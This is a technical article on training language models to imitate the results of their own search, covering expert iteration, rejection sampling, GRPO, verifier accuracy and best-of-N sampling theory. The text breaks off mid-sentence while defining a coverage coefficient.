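# Amortising search compute into a policy: training a model to imitate the results of its own search, and when that improves it

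## The loop of search, selection and imitation

Developers amortise search into a policy to improve a machine-learning model. They let the model use a lot of computation to search for good outputs, then keep the outputs that pass a check and train the model to produce similar ones directly. Arthur Samuel used an early form of this method for a checkers program in the 1950s. The method later produced Go programs stronger than any human player, and developers of language models now use it for mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can check the answer.

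The usual justification for this loop is that recognising a good output is easier than generating one. For example, checking a completed sudoku takes a minute or two, while solving it takes longer. Recognition is often easier, but the model may still never generate a good output, or may learn nothing from one.

### Policies, search and verifiers

A policy maps a situation to a probability distribution over possible outputs. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, writes a policy for games as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$ and the output is a text $y$, so the policy is $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model samples its answer from this distribution, so the same prompt can lead to a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The method depends on this variation, because selection requires answers that differ.

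Search is any procedure that uses extra computation at run time to find a better output than the policy would normally give. A chess program searches when it plays out continuations before it moves. The simplest search for a language model is best-of-N, which draws N outputs and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. A verifier is anything that judges an output, such as a proof checker, the rules of a game, a set of tests, the model itself, a second model trained to predict scores, or a person.

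Distillation means training a policy to reproduce the outputs of a procedure that is stronger or uses more compute. That procedure is often a larger model, but here it is the same model using search.

Amortising search means doing it once, during training, so that later outputs of similar quality take less compute. Suppose a developer runs best-of-8 on 10,000 practice tasks, generating 80,000 outputs, and trains the model on the best output for each task. If the trained model's first attempt were as good as the old model's best of eight, each later request would need seven fewer outputs, and the savings would offset the search after about 11,400 requests, not counting the compute for the training run. If the first attempt falls short of the old best of eight, the developer gets only part of the improvement from the same amount of search.

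### One round with eight programs

For example, a developer might ask a model to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and sample eight programs. Two crash. Three return the middle element without sorting the list first, which gives the right answer only when the list is already in order. The other three work, and only they pass when the developer runs all eight on a handful of test lists with known medians.

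The developer stores those three programs with the prompt, does the same for several thousand other tasks, and then fine-tunes the model, which means training an already trained model on new examples. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to raise the sum of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the stored pairs. This may also improve the model's answers to other tasks, because the same parameters produce all of its answers. For example, a change that makes the model more likely to sort before indexing when it computes a median may also make it more likely to do so when someone asks for a percentile.

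In the next round, the new policy writes the candidates. If five of its eight attempts at the median are correct, up from three, it probably also solves a few harder tasks on which all eight attempts used to fail. Those solutions then enter the training set for the first time.

The loop produces candidates, checks them, trains on those that pass, and repeats. Before any training, selection raised the share of working programs from three in eight candidates to all of the stored set. This rise in average quality is called the generation-verification gap. The trained policy normally recovers only some of it, and the difference in quality between the selected outputs and the policy trained on them is called the update error.

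Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, divide the process along similar lines, into acquiring data, selecting it, optimising the model and refining its outputs at the time of use, with evaluation throughout. Their definition of self-improvement allows outside verifiers and teacher models, as long as the loop runs without continuous human supervision.

### From checkers to language models

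Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. The program usually looked at least three moves ahead. It scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces and the freedom to move, then worked backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. The score from this lookahead was a better guide than the weighted sum applied directly to the current position, and Samuel used the difference in two ways.

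One version of Samuel's program stored positions with their backed-up scores. When a later three-move search ended on a stored position, that score already included three moves of lookahead, so the search in effect reached six. The other version adjusted the weights in the scoring formula to bring the current position's score closer to the one found by lookahead. Samuel noted that a perfect formula would be equivalent to always looking ahead to the end of the game. This was already amortised search, although the program learned to score positions rather than choose moves, and it still searched when it played.

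The version with a table of about 53,000 stored positions played strong openings and a sound endgame, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that improving it would take at least twenty times as many entries. The version that adjusted its formula played a good middle game after only 28 games but remained weak in the opening. Unlike a table, which helps only when a stored position comes up again, a formula (or today a neural network) can apply what the search found to positions that have never been searched.

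Samuel's only measure of how well the program was doing was the formula he wanted to improve. The weights could in principle have drifted towards features that lookahead always confirms but that have nothing to do with winning, such as the number of squares on the board. He prevented this by keeping a piece-difference term in the formula that the program could not change.

In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (2014), Guo, Singh and colleagues trained a neural network to play seven Atari video games by imitating Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each move from many simulated continuations. The search took seconds to choose a move, while the network took about a ten-thousandth of a second. They collected training data by having the search play each game 800 times, which took a computer a few days per game.

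The basic version of their move-predicting network outscored DQN, until then the best program that could play in real time, in six of the seven games. It scored lower than the search it was trained to imitate in all seven, by about a quarter in Beam Rider (5,342 points against 7,233) and by more than 70 per cent in Space Invaders (672 against 2,354). The search could read the exact state of the game from the emulator and play it forward, while the network received only the last four screen images, so the network may not have been able to close the whole gap.

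The teacher in that experiment never improved. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) instead let each newly trained network guide the next round of search, and they named this scheme expert iteration. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero also followed it.

Search became cruder with language models. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe, known as rejection sampling or RAFT, which is to sample several answers to each prompt, keep those with the highest reward, and fine-tune the model on them. STaR, an earlier variant from 2022, generated a single answer per problem. For difficult problems, it put the correct answer in the prompt and had the model produce the reasoning that leads to it. Where no exact check exists, developers rank the answers with a reward model, a network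 trained to predict which answers people prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this procedure and says the literature documents its practical details poorly, including which prompts to use and how to choose the reward model.

After OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, attention moved to reinforcement learning with rewards from a verifier. Rejection sampling is still used alongside it to turn what reinforcement learning has found into a clean dataset. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents that act in the physical world, uses it between two stages of reinforcement learning. Reasoning is sampled from the model that the first stage produced and kept only if the final answer is correct, favouring questions on which the samples agree. This yields about a million examples, which are used to train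 a clean earlier checkpoint. The resulting model is the starting point for the second stage.

### How this relates to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the developer supplies a reward $r(x,y)$ and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy so that the expected reward $J(\theta)$ rises. The gradient, which is the direction in which $J$ rises fastest, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

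In practice this means sampling some outputs and raising the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. If the reward is 1 for a program that passes the tests and 0 for one that fails, the failures contribute nothing to the average, leaving the gradient for fine-tuning on the programs that passed. So for the first step, training on the three working median programs moves the parameters in the same direction as reinforcement learning on all eight. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) accordingly treats RAFT as a special case of REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that follows this gradient.

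Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning diverge after the first step because fine-tuning keeps using outputs from the old policy, whereas reinforcement learning samples new ones or corrects for the change in policy. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on filtered data still maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when the reward is sparse.

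Most current algorithms also learn from failures. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train R1, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight programs pass, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each working program gets a weight of about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. The algorithm then raises the probability of the working programs and lowers that of the failing ones.

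It is not clear how much a model gains from training on its failures as well as its successes. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over three benchmarks. RAFT, which trains only on correct answers, raised accuracy from 23.6 to 52.3 per cent, and a variant that corrects for samples having come from an earlier version of the model raised it to 56.1. GRPO, which also uses wrong answers, reached 56.3. Training only on correct answers was faster at first, but the model's answers quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it. Prompts on which every sampled answer was wrong could do harm, and most of GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE came from giving these prompts no weight.

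Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, found that ignoring failures did more harm, though mainly in one very small model. In that model, which had half a billion parameters and was trained on 1,800 problems, RAFT cut average accuracy on five English benchmarks from 19.8 to 8.7 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 25.6. In a model three times the size, RAFT raised accuracy from 32.8 to 36.0 per cent and GRPO raised it slightly more, to 37.3. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect in a leading model is unknown. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes one likely mechanism, which is that without negative examples, the objective keeps the policy close to the one that produced the samples and so limits how far it can move before it needs new ones.

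### The claim and its four conditions

The central claim is that a policy produces better outputs without search after training on outputs that its own search found and a verifier approved, and that it does so with a fraction of the compute that search takes per use. The claim depends on four conditions, whether the training is by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

1. The candidates have to include good ones. This depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the starting policy gives to good outputs. A solution with a one-in-four chance per attempt turns up in about 90 per cent of batches of eight. A solution with a one-in-a-thousand chance turns up in fewer than 1 per cent.
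2. The check has to be sound. What matters most is the false-accept rate, the share of bad outputs that the verifier lets through. Had the median tests used only lists of odd length, they would have passed programs that mishandle even lengths, and the model would have learned the mistake along with the rest.
3. The policy has to be able to learn the result. The gain from a round equals the generation-verification gap minus the update error, so a large gap is worth nothing if the policy cannot reproduce what the search found without searching.
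4. The loop must not degrade as it repeats. Each round trains on outputs of the previous policy, so an error that the verifier accepts once can become more common in the next batch, and a kind of solution that drops out of the samples may not come back.

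## Why a model can learn from its own selected outputs

A model that trains on its own outputs sees only what it produced itself, so it is not obvious how it could learn anything new. Information theory has a theorem that makes this objection precise, the data-processing inequality. The mutual information $I(X;W)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. If someone computes $Y$ from $X$ alone, then

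$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W).$$

For example, software can sharpen a blurry photograph of a number plate and make it easier to read, but the sharpened image contains no more information about the plate than the blurry one did. For a language model, let $W$ be the facts about which answers are correct, $X$ the model's parameters and $Y$ a set of answers sampled from the model. Then $Y$ cannot contain more information about $W$ than $X$ does. The randomness in sampling adds none, because the random numbers are independent of $W$.

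Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask why, given this inequality, training without outside feedback should improve a model. One reply is that an outside verifier adds information the model lacked. Another is that, even without a verifier, search can turn knowledge that takes a lot of compute to reach into knowledge that takes little.

### An outside verifier adds information

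*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introductory text, notes that the inequality holds only "in the absence of additional information sources". A verifier outside the model is such a source. The developer who tested eight median programs knew the medians of the test lists, and the tests brought that knowledge into the training set. The training set then depends on the verdicts $V$ as well as on the model, so the bound becomes $I(Y;W) \le I(X,V;W)$, where $I(X,V;W)$ can exceed $I(X;W)$.

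Testing a model's programs adds little information to its training set. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, so testing 80,000 programs adds at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. Everything else in the training set comes from the model, and the tests only select among programs it could already write.

The verifier's information can also mislead the model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated retraining of a model on outputs that a verifier has filtered. Filtering helps at first because it reduces noise, but in the long run the model converges to the verifier's knowledge, including any bias in it. The paper leaves the behaviour of verifiers in large language models to later work.

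### Search makes costly knowledge cheap

Mutual information includes everything that someone with unlimited computation could extract from the data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are useless until decrypted. The paper therefore defines information by what an observer with limited computation can predict. By that measure, decryption creates information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold.

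AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess, is a similar case. It starts with the rules and a short training program and ends with megabytes of learned parameters. Classical information theory implies that it learned almost nothing, because an observer with unlimited computation could derive those parameters from the rules and the program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) rejects that conclusion and proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computation can learn from data.

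They tested the measure on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models learned rule 15 almost at once because its patterns repeat. The models made no progress on rule 30, whose output looked random to them. On rule 54 they kept improving throughout training and learned far more structure than on the other two. All three rules are equally short, so how much a model can learn from the results of a computation depends on which computation it is. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the same measure to models that generate their own training data, and concludes that the data must be neither too simple nor too hard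 for the model at its current size.

Huang and colleagues make this argument for language models. The probability a language model assigns to any given answer is quick to calculate. Finding the most probable answer is much harder, and in the worst case there is no known efficient method. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent of the time. After A it chooses evenly among ten endings, and after B it always gives the same one. Picking the most likely word at each step gives an answer with a probability of 6 per cent, even though the answer starting with B has a probability of 40 per cent. Ten random samples would almost certainly include the B answer, and comparing the samples' probabilities would then show that it is the most likely.

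Huang and colleagues call this process sharpening. They drew up to 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and, without an outside verifier, kept the answer with the highest probability under the model that produced it. This often beat picking the most likely word at each step. Fine-tuning some of the models on the selected answers also improved them, so a single answer from a fine-tuned model achieved part of the improvement that had previously required many samples. The method works only where the model's more probable answers also tend to be correct, as they did for one of the models on a set of competition mathematics problems, and it needs more samples when the best answer is less probable.

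There is still a limit to what a model can learn this way. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a paper sceptical of self-improvement, accepts that more computation can give a system better access to information it already has, but points out that it cannot go beyond the information in the inputs. For example, a model cannot work out last night's football score by sampling a thousand guesses and training on the most likely one.

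How far a model can improve before it reaches the ceiling depends on the subject. A proof checker is outside the model, but its verdict follows from the proof and the rules of logic, which the model may already have learned. The checker mostly adds reliable computation, and the ceiling is everything that follows from the axioms. A laboratory measurement or a customer's complaint adds information that no amount of computation would have produced.

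### The gap and the update error

Neither reply determines how large the improvement will be. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a framework in which the gain from one round depends on two quantities that a developer can measure separately.

Let the utility $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of output $y$ for prompt $x$, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The quality of a policy is its average utility over prompts and outputs:

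$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[u(x,y)\big].$$

The developer usually cannot see $u$ and uses the verifier's score $\hat u(x,y)$ instead. A weight function $w$ turns each score into a weight of zero or more. Selection then changes the old policy into a reweighted distribution:

$$\pi_{\text{sel}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, w(\hat u(x,y))}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)\, w(\hat u(x,y'))}.$$

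The denominator adds up the weighted probabilities of all possible outputs $y'$, so the new probabilities sum to 1. In rejection sampling, $w$ is 1 for scores at or above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the old policy corresponds to $w = \exp(\hat u/\beta)$, where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. If $\beta = 0.5$, an output with a score of 1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of an output with a score of 0.

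In these terms, the generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap} = J(\pi_{\text{sel}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

Song and colleagues illustrate the gap with a word problem about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. A model gives five answers, three correct ($10) and two wrong ($6 and $8). The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and the $8 answer. Accuracy is 60 per cent among all five answers and 66.7 per cent among the accepted ones, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

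Let $\pi_{\text{new}}$ be the policy after training on the selected outputs, and $\varepsilon$ an upper limit on the size of the update error. The total change in quality is the change from selection plus the change from imitation, and imitation can lower quality by at most $\varepsilon$. It follows that

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge \text{gap} - \varepsilon.$$

In the babysitting example, the new policy is at least 4.7 points better than the old one if training loses no more than 2 points, but the inequality doesn't guarantee an improvement if training could lose 10.

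Song and colleagues name three conditions for improvement, which are that the outputs vary in quality, that the verifier is informative, and that the new policy imitates the selected outputs closely. Some algebra shows how the gap depends on the first two. For a single prompt,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where the covariance and the average are over the old policy's outputs. The covariance is positive when better outputs tend to get larger weights. It is zero if all the outputs are equally good, as when a model always gives the same answer, and it is also zero if the weights have nothing to do with quality. If the verifier tends to prefer worse outputs, the gap is negative and selection does harm. A developer who has the true answers to a small set of questions can notice this and reverse the weights.

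The third condition is that the update error is small. When utility is 0 or 1, the difference in accuracy between two policies is at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outputs. So if training brings the new policy within 0.05 of the selected distribution, its accuracy is at most 5 percentage points lower than that distribution's.

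The new policy can also score higher than the outputs it trained on. If a benchmark accepts answers only in a certain format, fine-tuning may raise the score by teaching the format, without improving the underlying answers. Practice on easy problems could also improve a model's reasoning on harder ones, but Song and colleagues saw only the formatting effect in their experiments. They therefore prefer to measure the gap before training rather than compare scores before and after.

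The gap also depends on how much room the model has to improve. A model that is already right 99 per cent of the time cannot have a gap of more than 1 percentage point, and its few remaining errors are probably hard to spot. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the largest improvement possible.

### The share of accepted outputs that are correct

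When answers are simply right or wrong, three numbers determine the gap. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's outputs that are correct, $t$ the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and $f$ its false-accept rate. Of all outputs, a share $pt$ is correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)f$ is incorrect and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

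Suppose a model is right 20 per cent of the time, and a verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct outputs and 10 per cent of incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 200 are correct and the verifier accepts 180 of them. It also accepts 80 of the 800 incorrect outputs. So 180 of the 260 accepted outputs are correct, or 69 per cent, which is 49 points higher than the model's own accuracy.

Now suppose the verifier accepts 90 per cent of the incorrect outputs as well. It accepts 180 correct outputs and 720 incorrect ones, and the share that is correct is still 20 per cent. The same happens whenever $t = f$, because both terms in the denominator then contain $t$, which cancels and leaves $p$. The gap in general is

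$$\frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{pt+(1-p)f},$$

which is positive only if $t$ is greater than $f$. In terms of the first reply to the information-theoretic objection, each verdict in the 69 per cent example carries about 0.36 bits of information about whether the output is correct. When $t = f$ it carries none.

*Odds Law* (2026) states the same result in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by $t/f$. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 4 and the verifier multiplies them by 9, giving 9 to 4. Only the ratio affects the quality of the accepted outputs, so a stricter verifier with $t = 0.09$ and $f = 0.01$ also gives 69 per cent. But the stricter verifier accepts only about one output in 38, compared with about one in 4, so collecting the same amount of training data takes ten times as many samples.

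If the developer draws only a few samples, the verifier may reject all of them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying the chance that the verifier accepts anything by the share of accepted outputs that are correct. With eight samples in the example, the chance of at least one acceptance is 91 per cent, so picking an accepted output at random gives a correct answer to 63 per cent of the prompts. The 9 per cent of prompts with no accepted output are failures when the output is for a user, but the developer can leave them out when the output is for training.

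Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested whether this calculation predicts the actual improvement. They paired each of 12 models as a solver with each of the 12 as a verifier, and let the solver try up to ten times until the verifier accepted an answer. The share of accepted answers that were correct, minus the solver's starting accuracy, predicted the improvement well, and did so better with ten attempts than with three. They measured only the effect of selection and did not train the models on the results.

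In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, and added artificial errors to the verdicts. A correct program earned an average reward of $t$ and an incorrect one an average reward of $f$. The model improved when $t$ was greater than $f$ and got worse when $t$ was smaller, because GRPO compares each program with the group's average and so learns from the difference, $t - f$. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, describes the same relation.

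Rad and colleagues find that, in theory, any verifier with $t$ greater than $f$ eventually leads to perfect accuracy, and errors in the verdicts only slow the process. The odds calculation shows why. If the new policy reproduces the selected outputs exactly, a second round multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 81 to 4, or 95 per cent. This assumes that the verifier's errors are independent from one round to the next. A fixed set of tests passes the same faulty programs in every round, so if a policy produced only programs that had already passed, its accuracy would stay at 69 per cent.

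### When the verifier learns from the same data

The data-processing objection is hardest to answer when the verifier is a reward model that learned from the same data as the policy. Many developers first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They could instead train the policy directly on the same choices. Training through a reward model usually works better, even though, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, passing the data through a reward model can only lose information and sampling from the policy cannot add any.

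They compared the two methods on a summarisation task. Both started from the same model, which already had some training on example summaries, and used the same human choices between pairs of summaries. For direct training they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred summary relative to the rejected one. For the other method they first trained a reward model, which was the same network with one extra layer. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became a new pair for DPO. Everything but the pairs was the same. GPT-4o judged how often the resulting summaries were better than ones written by people, with these results in a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*:

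| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters (%) | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Direct training | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Direct training, two passes over the data | 52.2 | not reported |
| Through a reward model, from the starting model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Through a reward model, after direct training | 59.3 | 59.4 |

After direct training had finished, the reward model raised the smaller model's win rate from 49.7 to 59.3 per cent without any new human choices, so the existing data contained information that direct training had not extracted.

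Any policy can act as a reward model, with the log-probability it gives a summary as the score. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods arrive at the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same set of scoring rules and training finds the exact optimum. The advantage must therefore come from something these assumptions leave out.

Several explanations did not fit the evidence. More training was not enough, since a second pass of direct training reached only 52.2 per cent. If the benefit came from having more samples, nearly tripling the number of prompts that the reward model labelled should have helped, but it made almost no difference. The reward model also did not need more varied data than the policy, because it still improved the directly trained policy when all its training summaries came from the starting model.

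Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is that a good verifier is often simpler than a good policy. To judge a route through a maze, a verifier only has to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to know the right direction at every point in the maze. If networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, a limited dataset may be enough to find a good verifier but not enough to find a good policy directly. The second stage of training then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple verifier, which is a much smaller set. Their experiments support this: a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of N summaries as one the same size as the policy.

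If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as complicated as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, so choosing a good one needed little planning. GPT-4o supplied the preferences, and training through a reward model improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

The other test replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference summary. A perfect verifier for this score would have to store the reference summaries, and anyone who had them could copy them. Training through a reward model did not improve the score. An extra pass of direct training raised it slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

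### What the summarisation experiments leave open

Both tests came out as predicted, but each changed more than one thing. Two-word summaries can differ less in quality, which would shrink the benefit of any selection. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model could not see the reference summary that determined the score, so it may have been a poor verifier, which would also have removed the advantage. Neither test directly measured how complicated the reward models or the policies were.

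Swamy and colleagues also predict that the advantage would vanish with unlimited data, because direct training would then have enough examples to find the best policy. In their experiments, the advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as they used more of the dataset. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for the advantage to disappear. That is possible, but it means the prediction remains untested. All the main comparisons used small models on one kind of task.

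Swamy and colleagues argue that ordinary reward models judge better than policies because a policy must also learn to produce good answers, which makes it harder to train as a judge. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason, and proves that a policy can learn to judge answers without learning to produce them. Razin and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and hard to find. With its own probabilities as scores, the model told correct routes from incorrect ones on new networks 99.3 per cent of the time, slightly better than an ordinary reward model at 98.0 per cent, even though it could not produce a single correct route.

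Their explanation is that a policy's score depends on the exact words of an answer, while an ordinary reward model uses the network's internal representation, which captures more of the meaning. In another experiment, they trained both kinds of judge to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, and then paraphrased the answers. The ordinary reward models still judged all of them correctly, while the policies judged only about 2 per cent correctly. If the same happened with the summaries, the reward model may have helped because it generalised better across wordings, and not because judging was simpler than writing.

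*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simplified case, part of what Swamy and colleagues propose, namely that a simple verifier can take less data to learn. Suppose the quality of an answer depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. With $n$ examples, the error of a reward model, which serves as the verifier, can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while the error of direct training is at least proportional to $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, $k \log d$ is about 35, compared with 1,000 for $d$, although the actual ratio also depends on constants the formulas omit.

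The same paper shows that, with unlimited data, direct training does at least as well as training through a reward model, and can do better, when the reward model cannot represent what people prefer but the policy can represent the best behaviour. Training through a verifier helps when the verifier is easier to learn than the policy and can still represent what makes an output good.

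## Sampling: whether a good output is among the candidates

Even a perfect verifier can only choose among the outputs the policy generates. If, for example, all eight attempts at a program are wrong, the round adds nothing to the training set for that task. How often this happens depends on the policy and on how many samples the developer draws.

### How many samples a good output takes

Let $p$ be the probability that a single output is good. The developer samples each output separately from the same policy, so the outputs are independent, and all $N$ of them are bad with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of finding at least one good output is therefore

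$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Suppose each sample has probability $p = 0.001$ of being good. A thousand samples then contain a good output only 63 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent, the chance that all $N$ samples fail, $0.999^N$, must fall to 0.05. This gives $N = \log 0.05 / \log 0.999 \approx 2{,}994.2$, so the developer needs 2,995 samples. For any small $p$, the first good output takes $1/p$ samples on average, and a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one takes about $3/p$.

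This formula holds for one problem at a time. If $p is an average over many problems, the formula overestimates the share that will be solved. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used Gemma-2B to draw 10,000 programs for each problem in a set of programming-contest problems. On average, 0.02 per cent of the programs were correct. If that rate had applied to every problem, 10,000 samples per problem would have solved about 86 per cent of the problems. The samples actually solved 7.1 per cent, so most of the correct programs must have come from a few problems.

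Pass@k is the share of problems with at least one correct output among $k$ samples. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why it rises slowly. On each of 128 competition mathematics problems, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula $(1-p)^k$ predicts, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The average over problems improved only as a power law, because some problems had a $p$ very close to zero. If the values of $p$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after $k$ attempts would be $1/(k+1)$, so 9 attempts would leave 10 per cent of problems unsolved and 99 would leave 1 per cent. On a single problem with $p = 0.5$, by contrast, eight attempts bring the failure rate down to 0.4 per cent.

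A developer can use this to decide whether more sampling is worth it. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the distribution of $p$ from a modest number of samples, including the number of problems with no successes, and use it to calculate pass@k for much larger $k$. On artificial data, this method recovered the power law's exponent with 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples than extending the curve directly.

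### Best-of-N as a new policy

Best-of-N also maps a prompt to a distribution over outputs, so it is itself a policy, and it is the one that fine-tuning then tries to copy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write it out exactly. Assume that no two outputs get the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns $y$ when all $N$ samples score no higher than $y$ but not all of them score lower, so

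$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

If a policy gives a bad answer 70 per cent of the time, a fair one 20 per cent and a good one 10 per cent, best-of-4 returns the bad answer 24 per cent of the time ($0.7^4$), the fair one 42 per cent ($0.9^4 - 0.7^4$) and the good one 34 per cent. This makes the good answer 3.4 times as likely. Best-of-4 can never make an answer more than four times as likely, because $a^N - b^N$ is never more than $N(a-b)$ when $0 \le b \le a \le 1$.

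The usual measure of how far this moves the policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_N(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x))$ over outputs drawn from $\pi_N$. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-N,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

At $N = 64$ the right-hand side is about 3.2 nats, so on geometric average the selected outputs are at most about 24 times as likely under best-of-64 as under the starting policy. Each further doubling of $N$ adds at most about 0.7 nats.

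Several earlier papers treated this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound, and sometimes a loose one. With two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as $N$ increases. The expression is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the $N$ samples rarely include duplicates, as with long texts whose scores all differ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound with a different proof, and also bounds other measures of divergence.

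The bound limits what one round can do for a hard problem. If the starting policy solves a problem one time in a thousand, any policy that always solves it must differ from the starting policy by at least $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, on that prompt. Best-of-64 differs from the starting policy by less than half of that. It raises the success rate from 0.1 to 6.2 per cent, so a new policy that copied it perfectly would still fail 15 times out of 16. When the starting success rate is $p = 0.25$, the required difference is only 1.4 nats, and best-of-64 almost always solves the problem.

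In theory, repeating the round takes fewer samples than increasing $N$ to get the same result. If the new policy reproduces best-of-8 exactly, $F$ becomes $F^8$, and best-of-8 from the new policy gives $F^{64}$. Two rounds with eight samples each therefore match one round with 64. In practice, each round's update introduces error, and these figures apply only to the prompts that the developer searched. Because all prompts share the same parameters, training can move the policy more or less than this on any prompt.

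Increasing $N$ also has diminishing returns. As ranked by the verifier, best-of-N beats a single sample at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, which is already 98.5 per cent at $N = 64$. If the verifier is flawed, increasing $N$ can make the selected output worse.

### What poor coverage costs

These figures concern one prompt. Huang and colleagues, who studied models that select their own most probable answers, work out the cost for a whole training run. Let $y^*(x)$ be the answer that the starting policy considers most probable for prompt $x$. They define the coverage coefficient as

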